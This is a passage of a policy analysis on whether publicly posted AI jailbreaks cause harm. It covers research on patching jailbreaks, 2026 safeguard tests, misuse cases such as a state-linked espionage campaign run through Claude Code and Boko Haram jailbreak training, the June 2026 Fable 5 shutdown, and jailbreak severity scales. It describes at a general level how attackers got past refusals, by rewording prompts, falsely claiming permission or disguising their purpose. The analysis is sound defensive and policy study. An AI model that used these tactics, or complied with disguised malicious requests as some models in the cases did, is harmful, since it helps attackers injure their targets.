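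Defences that rely on recognising known prompts are fragile. When Shen and colleagues automatically reworded the blocked prompts, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The most effective prompt's success rate had fallen to 48%, but rewording raised the best result to 86%. Beating a prompt's earlier success rate usually took fewer than ten attempts.

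Obscure prompts succeeded more often than famous ones. Three from smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November without any rewording. OpenAI may never have seen them, although Shen and colleagues could not confirm this. None of these figures describes a current model, but a patch can fail in the same way wherever a provider blocks the examples it has seen but not similar ones.

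### What publicity does to a repair

When a jailbreak goes viral, people copy it, shorten it, adapt it to another model or change whatever seems to have stopped working. They do by hand what Shen and colleagues did automatically. If ten attempts are often enough to get around a weak patch, a forum with a few hundred active members could find a working version and post it within a day. The provider then has to start again, with several variants of the original to block.

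The provider can also learn from the same posts what people are trying, and use each one as a free training example. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from very few examples. Using six published types of attack and three language models, they gave the defender one successful example of each attack. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different forbidden requests. The researchers used the imitations to retrain a classifier that screened requests before they reached the main model.

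The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attempts of the same type and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the defender had not seen. Much of the drop came from the imitations. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier was trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time with the full set of imitations. The classifier blocked hardly any more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues also tried filters that look for set patterns of text. These worked well against the original attacks but noticeably worse against the altered ones, which fits what happened to OpenAI's update.

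These results weaken a common argument for immediate publication. Larkspur can make a decent patch with one working prompt, which Ines can send privately, and a language model to imitate it, so it doesn't need hundreds of public variants. Public variants would still help somewhat, because people think of changes that the model doesn't, and the gap between 240-fold and 15-fold suggests that such changes matter.

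But if Ines writes only to Larkspur, a competitor with the same weakness gets no example to train on. Researchers such as Piet and colleagues, who rely on public prompts, don't get one either.

Examples of old jailbreaks protect a model less well than examples of the attack it faces. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that succeeded 53% of the time on average against three small open-weight models. Showing the models refusals to a different, older attack reduced this only to about 42%. In wider tests of three attacks, four examples of the attack being tested brought the average success rate below 10%.

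Chen and colleagues' system works without any retraining. It stores examples of refused jailbreaks, looks up those most similar to each incoming request and gives them to the model along with the request. For two of the three attacks, it found the right examples almost every time, even among 50,000 others. A provider could use such a method as a stopgap within hours while its engineers retrain the classifier, though Chen and colleagues haven't shown that it works on the largest models.

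According to Peng and colleagues, a fast repair helps only if the jailbreak is discovered quickly, the fix is released quickly, and each individual failure is low-stakes. Whether a single failure is low-stakes depends on the crime. A ransomware gang that needs a model's help for weeks loses it when the patch arrives on the third day. But if a single answer supplies the missing step in making a weapon, even a patch an hour later is too late. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how a provider generates its imitation jailbreaks may be able to design attacks around them. Publishing the details of a repair could therefore help attackers.

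### How strong the safeguards were in 2026

By 2026 the best safeguards were far stronger than anything Shen and colleagues had tested. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the useful detail of an unprotected model's answer. Testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the older classifiers, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. They found none that worked on all eight against the newest system in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

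Anthropic employees ran this evaluation of their own company's product, and they acknowledge one gap. Testers in the company's bounty programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The 1,700 hours without success therefore show that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, but they can't rule one out.

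Getting past a safeguard may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks, similar to those that had beaten the older classifiers, on a set of very difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. That is a large loss for an attacker who wants reliable technical help, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that reduces accuracy less.

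FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard compares companies. The organisation tested each of the four models with 1,000 random combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques and another 500 guided by experts, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Expertise made a large difference. The random combinations yielded only 63 of Grok's 448 jailbreaks and 18 of Gemini's 249, although they outnumbered the expert-guided ones two to one.

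FAR.AI also estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak with its software. The estimate was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The search never succeeded for the other two models, so FAR.AI could only put the cost above roughly $14,200. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes clear that these are search costs, not market prices. An attacker would also need comparable software, which someone has to build first.

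The comparison has other limits. FAR.AI left out more complex attacks that adapt as they go, and it didn't measure whether the answers would have helped a criminal. Its finding of zero already needs qualifying. On August 3, five days after the leaderboard launched, Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. CNAS expects the balance between attackers and defenders to keep shifting, since each has had a clear advantage at times.

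For the two weaker models, the slow steps of a repair can't be the main explanation. FAR.AI maintains that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class.

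The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Making a model resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet is long-term work, but blocking a documented class of attacks with a classifier seems to take days or weeks, if the experimental results carry over to large commercial systems. A provider that hasn't done so has probably given it low priority or decided that blocking the attacks isn't worth the extra false positives and computing costs.

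Search costs also affect how much a rule against sharing could achieve. Only the person who finds a jailbreak pays for the search, and others can copy it for free until the patch takes effect. When a search costs $58, keeping one prompt secret protects very little, because almost anyone with the software can find another. But novices would probably never find a prompt that costs more than $14,000 to search for, so withholding it until the provider has a patch could prevent a good deal of misuse.

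## Reports of real misuse and what they prove

The evidence on whether criminals have relied on posted jailbreaks consists of case reports: what providers learned about accounts they banned, what security companies found in attackers' files and, in one case, what former fighters told an interviewer. Many of the cases involve serious harm and a bypassed safeguard, but tracing the harm to a publicly posted jailbreak is much harder.

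The same four questions apply to every case. Did the attacker use a jailbreak? Had someone posted it publicly, or was it the attacker's own? Did it increase what the attacker could do? Would removing the public post have prevented the harm? Removal would have prevented the harm only if the attacker copied the post, could not easily have found or invented another jailbreak, and had no other tool that would have worked.

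It can be hard to say whether someone used a jailbreak. If a user lies about having permission and the model then gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented, the lie is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but people can think of lying without learning it from a forum. Stealing a customer's access key is not a jailbreak, because the thief uses the service in the customer's name with the safeguards still in place.

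### The spying campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, in which the attackers took passwords and internal data. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

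The operators got Claude to take part by pretending to be security professionals doing defensive tests. This jailbreak was apparently their own, since Anthropic mentions no public source for it. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

Claude mostly saved the group time and labour. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source testing tools. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A well-funded state group could probably have attacked many of the same targets with more staff, and deleting jailbreak posts would almost certainly not have stopped it.

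### Boko Haram's training sessions

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in 57 face-to-face sessions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises the study. Both main factions used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for help with explosives, captured weapons and battle plans. One former member credited AI with making the group's bombs more powerful. Another said they had learned from it that 20 fighters could sometimes do better than 200.

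Former members of one faction described foreign operatives who brought laptops to the camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders how to use and jailbreak the models. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one of these sessions. One former commander told Juelich, "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions." Trained users could ask outside contacts for help when a model refused a request. Lower-ranking fighters generally had to pass their questions to commanders or a specialist AI unit.

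The trainers may have copied their techniques from public forums, in which case early removal might have slowed them down, but their source is unknown. Once a trainer has memorised a technique or saved it on a laptop, deleting the original post has no effect on the camp, but a patch by the provider still does, at least until the trainers find another technique.

The interviews are good evidence that the training took place and of how the factions organised it, because the interviewees were there. They are weaker evidence of a capability gain. Bombs can improve for many reasons, and some of the group's questions were general enough that a model might have answered them without a jailbreak. Juelich did not measure how much AI helped and does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the case as a reason for urgency, partly because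 some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons, though the group has so far used AI for conventional weapons.

Other reports of extremist use often don't involve a known jailbreak. The German broadcaster DW mentions a 16-year-old who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at a Finnish school in May 2025. The teenager may not have needed to bypass any safeguard to get that help, and many attackers have written manifestos without a chatbot.

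### Russian-speaking criminals

The security company Cato Networks reported the clearest connection between a posted jailbreak and a criminal product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, Cato followed someone calling himself Trim, who posted a guide to six ways around Claude's safeguards on a Russian-language forum on March 31, 2026. Another member confirmed in a detailed reply that they worked. By June 21, Trim was advertising a website vulnerability scanner built on the same jailbreaks and offering free access to the first 50 testers.

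Removing the guide would not have stopped Trim, who had the jailbreaks before he posted them. It might have stopped some of the forum's readers, although anyone who used the finished tool didn't need the guide. Cato named no victims, and the tool's advertised performance was Trim's own claim. The tool also ran 14 conventional scanning programs, so it isn't clear how much the jailbroken model added.

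There is less evidence in other Russian-speaking cases. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banning ChatGPT accounts whose users were trying to develop malware, including programs that steal passwords. OpenAI connected the accounts to criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. Providers also ban people for failed attempts, so a ban alone doesn't prove that anyone got past the safeguards.

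AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a much more damaging campaign. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, an unsophisticated attacker used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The devices were exposed to the internet and had weak passwords with no second login step. AI evidently helped the attacker work on a large scale, but nothing establishes that a jailbreak was necessary. An honest administrator might request much of the same code to manage hundreds of devices.

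### What attackers typed

Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, studied prompt logs and other files that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. The logs are unusually good evidence of how people get past safeguards because they contain the attackers' own words. Most of the time, the attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the models complied. The researchers found no sophisticated tricks.

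Nick Biasini of Talos had hoped for more protection, but he pointed out in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the models also have to serve people who look for security flaws for a living. A criminal may make the same claim and request as an honest tester.

One attacker, who understood little about programming but seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model raised more objections as the purpose became clear, but it had already written the basic tool. A Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for weaknesses in small apps inside Telegram. When one model refused to help, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

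Talos mostly found plain false claims in such logs, but copied prompts should be common if criminals depended heavily on prompts from forums. This suggests that many attackers in 2026 could manage without a ready-made jailbreak, though some may have learned from a forum that false claims work.

### Weapons, surveillance and sexual images

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid its purpose and got others through. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Banning the accounts could not undo all the help, because the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs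 without Claude.

In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building tools to spy on people, but refused less consistently when the user disguised the work. A user connected with China's security services was refused, tried again, and got guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for police control. Anthropic doesn't mention a copied public prompt in any of these three cases.

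A large fraud in the same collection probably needed no jailbreak. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI characters posed as real people. The characters talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

Sexual images of real people are a different kind of harm because a single picture can hurt the person it depicts. The best-known case is Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that the network sold illicit access to AI services and that customers used it to make fake intimate images of celebrities. Customers who buy such access may never see a public jailbreak, and someone with an open-weight image model may not need one.

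| Case | Jailbreak used? | Public or the attacker's own? | Capability gain? | Would removing a public post have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked spying (Anthropic) | Yes | Apparently their own | Yes, mainly speed and scale | Almost certainly not |
| Boko Haram (HSToday) | Yes, according to former members | Taught in person; original source unknown | Reported but not measured | Unknown |
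| Trim's scanning tool (Infosecurity Magazine) | Yes, according to the seller | Trim had it first, then posted it | Unknown | No victim known; the tool would still exist |
| 600 firewalls (AWS) | Unknown | Unknown | AI added scale; any gain from a jailbreak is unknown | Unknown |
| Website-flooding tool (Cisco Talos) | Yes, a false claim | Apparently the attacker's own | Some | Probably not |
| Telegram apps (Cisco Talos) | Tried, then switched models | Apparently the attacker's own | None from the jailbreak | No |
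| Yemeni rocket software (Anthropic) | Yes, for some requests | Unknown | Some, but the test apparently failed | Unknown |
| Sexual images of celebrities (Storm-2139) | Yes, Microsoft alleges | Sold as a service; original source unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these cases has a clear yes in the last column. This counts against the claim that public jailbreak posts have already caused a series of documented disasters. It doesn't show that such posts are harmless, because half the answers in that column are unknown.

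### Would another tool have served?

Sceptics of regulation argue that attackers take the easiest route, so if one jailbreak disappears they will use an open-weight model, a less careful provider or an ordinary web search. Several attackers did have substitutes ready. Trim's guide recommended other companies' models for occasions when Claude refused. Anthropic also found a platform for virologists, in countries where it offers no service, that automatically sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. (Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm.)

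Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, behaved similarly when it tried to copy the cyber abilities of American models by collecting their answers. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable hindered this, so Zhipu's employees turned to two models whose safeguards they judged weaker, the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. A rule that took Fable jailbreaks out of circulation would not have prevented this.

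Attackers may also find much of what they need without AI. A French-speaking attacker in Talos's files started from public research on a known software flaw. AI helped turn that research into a system that worked through a list of 9,180 internet addresses and collected data from 54 targets. The attacker could have assembled the information by hand, but it would have taken longer. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September 2026 collection depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI mainly replaced labour.

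Google reported in early 2026 that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operators gain breakthrough abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. This finding supports the sceptics for the period it covers, but several much stronger models, including Fable 5, came out later.

The substitution argument is weaker when the substitute is much worse. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments that would adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help, far less than a more capable model could have. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but the estimate is plausible. The Telegram attacker, by contrast, seems to have lost little by switching to an uncensored model.

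Whether another tool would have worked depends on the task. A free model may be good enough for routine attack code, but the gap between models can matter a great deal for expert biology. Even an adequate substitute takes some effort to find and set up, which may discourage a casual user but not a spy agency.

### Do ready-made prompts help people without skill?

Supporters of restrictions can accept most of this and reply that their main concern has always been people who could not produce a jailbreak themselves. Ready-made prompts mainly help these people, since spies and organised gangs can develop their own.

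There is good evidence that AI helps unskilled criminals. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would previously have taken years of training. The firewall attacker that AWS reported is another example. Boko Haram's use of trainers suggests that some users had to be taught how to get past refusals. A clear written guide could replace part of that teaching and would reach people without foreign contacts.

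In Talos's logs, by contrast, unskilled attackers usually got past the safeguards without much trouble but were then limited by their own lack of expertise. They could produce malicious tools that technically worked, but had little ability to repair or improve them. One Portuguese-speaking user with limited programming skills, who may have been a legitimate tester, had a model build and run a password-guessing program. It tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login, a problem that a better jailbreak would not have solved.

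Anthropic gives skill less weight than Talos does. In a study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that dangerous attackers were no longer distinguished by technical skill but by how they coordinated AI systems. The samples may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic studied people its own systems and investigators had caught, while Talos studied people who had carelessly exposed their files, which probably overrepresents less competent attackers. Coordinating several AI agents is also a skill, though not a traditional one.

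A ready-made prompt should matter most when a model's safeguards are too strong for a novice to get around with a simple lie. Yet there is hardly any public record of criminals misusing such models. Anthropic's September 2026 collection contains no misuse of Fable or the related Mythos models, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. Fable 5 had come out only in June, so the record is short. It may show that strong safeguards work, or that Anthropic missed some misuse. Either way, past cases provide little guidance about the models for which keeping a prompt secret could do the most good.

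### Why the cases don't give a rate

Researchers cannot calculate how often public jailbreaks lead to harm, because nobody knows how many people have used them or how many of those people caused harm that they otherwise would not have caused.

Providers detect only some misuse. Anthropic can observe misuse of Claude but not of a rival's service, and no provider can observe what someone does with an open-weight model at home. Anthropic also misses some misuse on its own service. In one of its Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. The Boko Haram training became public because former members talked to a researcher, and researchers have no equivalent source for most criminal groups.

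The number of banned accounts also depends on both how much misuse occurs and how much of it the company detects. If Larkspur bans 100 accounts one year and 200 the next, criminal use may have doubled, or Larkspur may have installed a classifier that catches twice as large a share of it. The count of 832 accounts in Anthropic's study has the same problem.

Providers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its September cases are not typical and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. This selection probably leaves out many of the cases most relevant to a rule on sharing, such as a teenager who pastes a famous prompt from Reddit and produces mediocre malware. Companies also have commercial reasons to appear vigilant, and perhaps to avoid publicising embarrassing failures. It is hard to say whether published cases make misuse look more or less common than it is.

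Anthropic came closer to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 distinct biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible harmful uses. This indicates how common harmless activity is relative to the worrying cases, but the search covered only one narrow group of users and didn't measure jailbreaks.

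Forum statistics measure what people discuss, which is weak evidence of actual misuse. In *Dark AI* (2026), the security company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 AI-related posts from underground sites and found that over 77% were about getting around the restrictions on public models. But people may talk most about jailbreaks when they can't get them to work, and Hughes and colleagues found much frustration of this kind on criminal forums.

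Deterred misuse leaves even less evidence. Threat reports are unlikely to include someone who gives up after a refusal, or who looks for a jailbreak, finds the post gone and loses interest. If removing posts deterred thousands of such people, the published cases would still consist mainly of determined attackers who found another way. Restrictions therefore appear to fail in these cases partly because the people they deterred are missing from the reports.

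Providers could answer at least one of the four questions much better. They have the text of many of the requests that led to bans, and they could compare it with public jailbreak collections and the dates on which prompts first appeared. They could then publish the share of banned accounts that had used a recently posted prompt, without publishing the prompts or identifying the users. This figure would show how often the attackers whom providers catch had relied on somebody else's post, although reworded copies would be easy to miss and the figure would not give a rate for all misuse.

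## A disputed jailbreak and a government shutdown: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market because of a reported jailbreak, although Anthropic knew of no harm done with it. The two sides never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. Their dispute led AI companies to propose scales for measuring severity, which a legislator might be tempted to borrow.

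### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive security work, because it can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, so officials' main worry about a jailbreak was that it might give users Mythos's abilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

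The first widely noticed claim of a bypass came from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user known for jailbreaks. Shortly after the release, Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5 and obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny posted several screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. Screenshots can't settle a disagreement like this, because readers can't tell from them how reliably the method works or whether the answers go beyond what a textbook offers.

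Amazon privately reported another finding to administration officials. The company, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, had tested Fable's safeguards, and it called the officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, to share a report of the results. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear why Amazon had run the tests and when it first contacted Anthropic about them.

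On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), the most detailed account of the administration's side, describes a call in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, urged the company to take Fable down voluntarily and work with the government on the problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not commit to removing it. Bessent told him that this was a "bad decision".

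An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

### An order aimed at the model

The order was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a specific company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos anywhere in the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not make it public. The law firm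 Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of such powers in this way.

In principle, Americans could have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow finding. It argued that by that standard, no leading developer could release a new model.

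The order restricted Anthropic and its customers but did not stop Pliny or anyone else from posting. The main accounts trace it to Amazon's report, not to the viral claim, and Amazon had kept its finding off the internet, much as supporters of a ban on publishing jailbreaks would wish. Such a ban would therefore have made no difference to the shutdown, the most drastic official response to a jailbreak so far.

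Keeping the report private also meant that few people outside the companies and the government could read it, so the public argument about the jailbreak's severity relied mostly on statements from people with something at stake.

### How serious was the finding?

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security and a co-author of international standards on disclosing software flaws, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable and other models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused an openly security-related request about the code but accepted an ordinary programming request. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

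Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model that finds, repairs and tests flaws. Anthropic calls it a minor bypass and adds that in one case Fable produced code demonstrating how a flaw could be exploited. Both may be describing the same kind of output, because a script that checks whether a repair works often has to attempt the attack. This is one reason classifiers have trouble separating defensive requests from hostile ones.

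Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave users no new capability. In its tests, weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Kimi is an open model, so withdrawing Fable did not take this ability away from anyone.

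The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic patched the problem. Another White House official said the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously and moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

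These accounts differ on whether Amodei refused to act or asked for time to understand the problem. An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon may have regarded a request for time as a refusal.

Officials also had a partial answer to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, so their test could show that a safeguard had failed but not how much an attacker might have gained against a difficult target. Haiku can handle the easy cases, but that doesn't show what Fable would do with hard ones without the same safeguard. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it published cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

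Some of the government's concern had little to do with the severity of the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the government was worried about China gaining access to the model and possibly copying its abilities by distillation (training another model on its answers). An order barring foreigners fits this worry better than it fits the jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as easily. Senator Warner questioned whether security concerns were really behind the order, pointing out to CyberScoop that the administration had been openly hostile toward Anthropic.

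In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when the government asked, even though there had been no jailbreak. That position is defensible because a company can't always tell over the phone what officials know, and a short pause would have done less damage than the order did.

The finding looks minor on the public evidence, which includes specific comparisons from Anthropic but none from the government. That evidence is one-sided, however, because Anthropic ran the comparisons and chose the outside expert. Nobody can repeat the tests without Amazon's report, and in late June CNAS still described the finding's severity as contested.

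### The return

On the Monday after the order, dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. The Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

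Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. Blocked requests are answered by Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so the classifier probably did little to stop anyone from getting help finding them. It makes more sense as a way to close a possible path to Fable's stronger abilities, or to meet the government's demand.

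Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The classifier's success rate is evidence against the first prediction, but the extra false positives in routine coding lend some support to the second. In a later essay, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that obstruct defenders while the flaws remain in the software.

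Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's specialists thought highly of the same safeguards whose reported failure led the Secretary to sign the order.

The order affected other companies too. One person familiar with the events described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", and an official said any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Techzine, a European technology news site, reports that OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models for a staggered release, apparently alarmed by what had happened to Fable. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant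 jailbreaks. It had said from the start that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Much of the June argument was about whether the jailbreak was "serious", a word for which the two sides had no common measure. Anthropic published an outline of one when it announced Fable's return and a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), days later. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes, which Anthropic defines as follows:

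- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. If it works on only a single software flaw, it scores 0.
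- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. The assessor assumes that the attacker already has the recipe, and considers skill with language models, not skill at hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the recipe. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

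The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total is a minimum, which staff may raise if, for example, the model has revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

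Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale include a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a database attack familiar from common tutorials (CJS-0), according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

Anthropic explains the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in logging software used by a huge number of programs. If a jailbreak in December 2021 had let a model find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The assessor would therefore have gone on to the other three axes and arrived at a serious rating.

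Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, Log4Shell, which every security scanner already detects. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if the prompt is public and works on the first attempt. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but other available tools have improved.

This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first. It also means a jailbreak's rating can fall without any repair if a competitor releases a stronger model with weaker safeguards. If several companies measure their jailbreaks against one another's products, each can truthfully report little capability gain while attackers become more capable.

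Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score zero, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Officials could have replied that the score should cover whatever the technique might have unlocked, not only the tasks that Amazon's researchers tried. A shared scale would have shown exactly where the two sides disagreed, but they could still have disagreed about the score.

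### The Forum's framework and CNAS's axes

The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026. The Forum's six member companies include Anthropic and Amazon, which were on opposite sides of the June report. The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* speculates that Anthropic contributed to it.

The assessor scores each of four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood add up to a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain matters most and limits how high or low that rating can go.

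A jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, and 3 if the model can attack about as well as it could without any safeguards. It scores 0 for scope if it works for only one specific action or target, and 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

A jailbreak scores 0 for deployment if an expert must steer it by hand, and 3 if a novice can use it to launch an automated attack. It scores 0 for discovery if finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or specialised computing equipment, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

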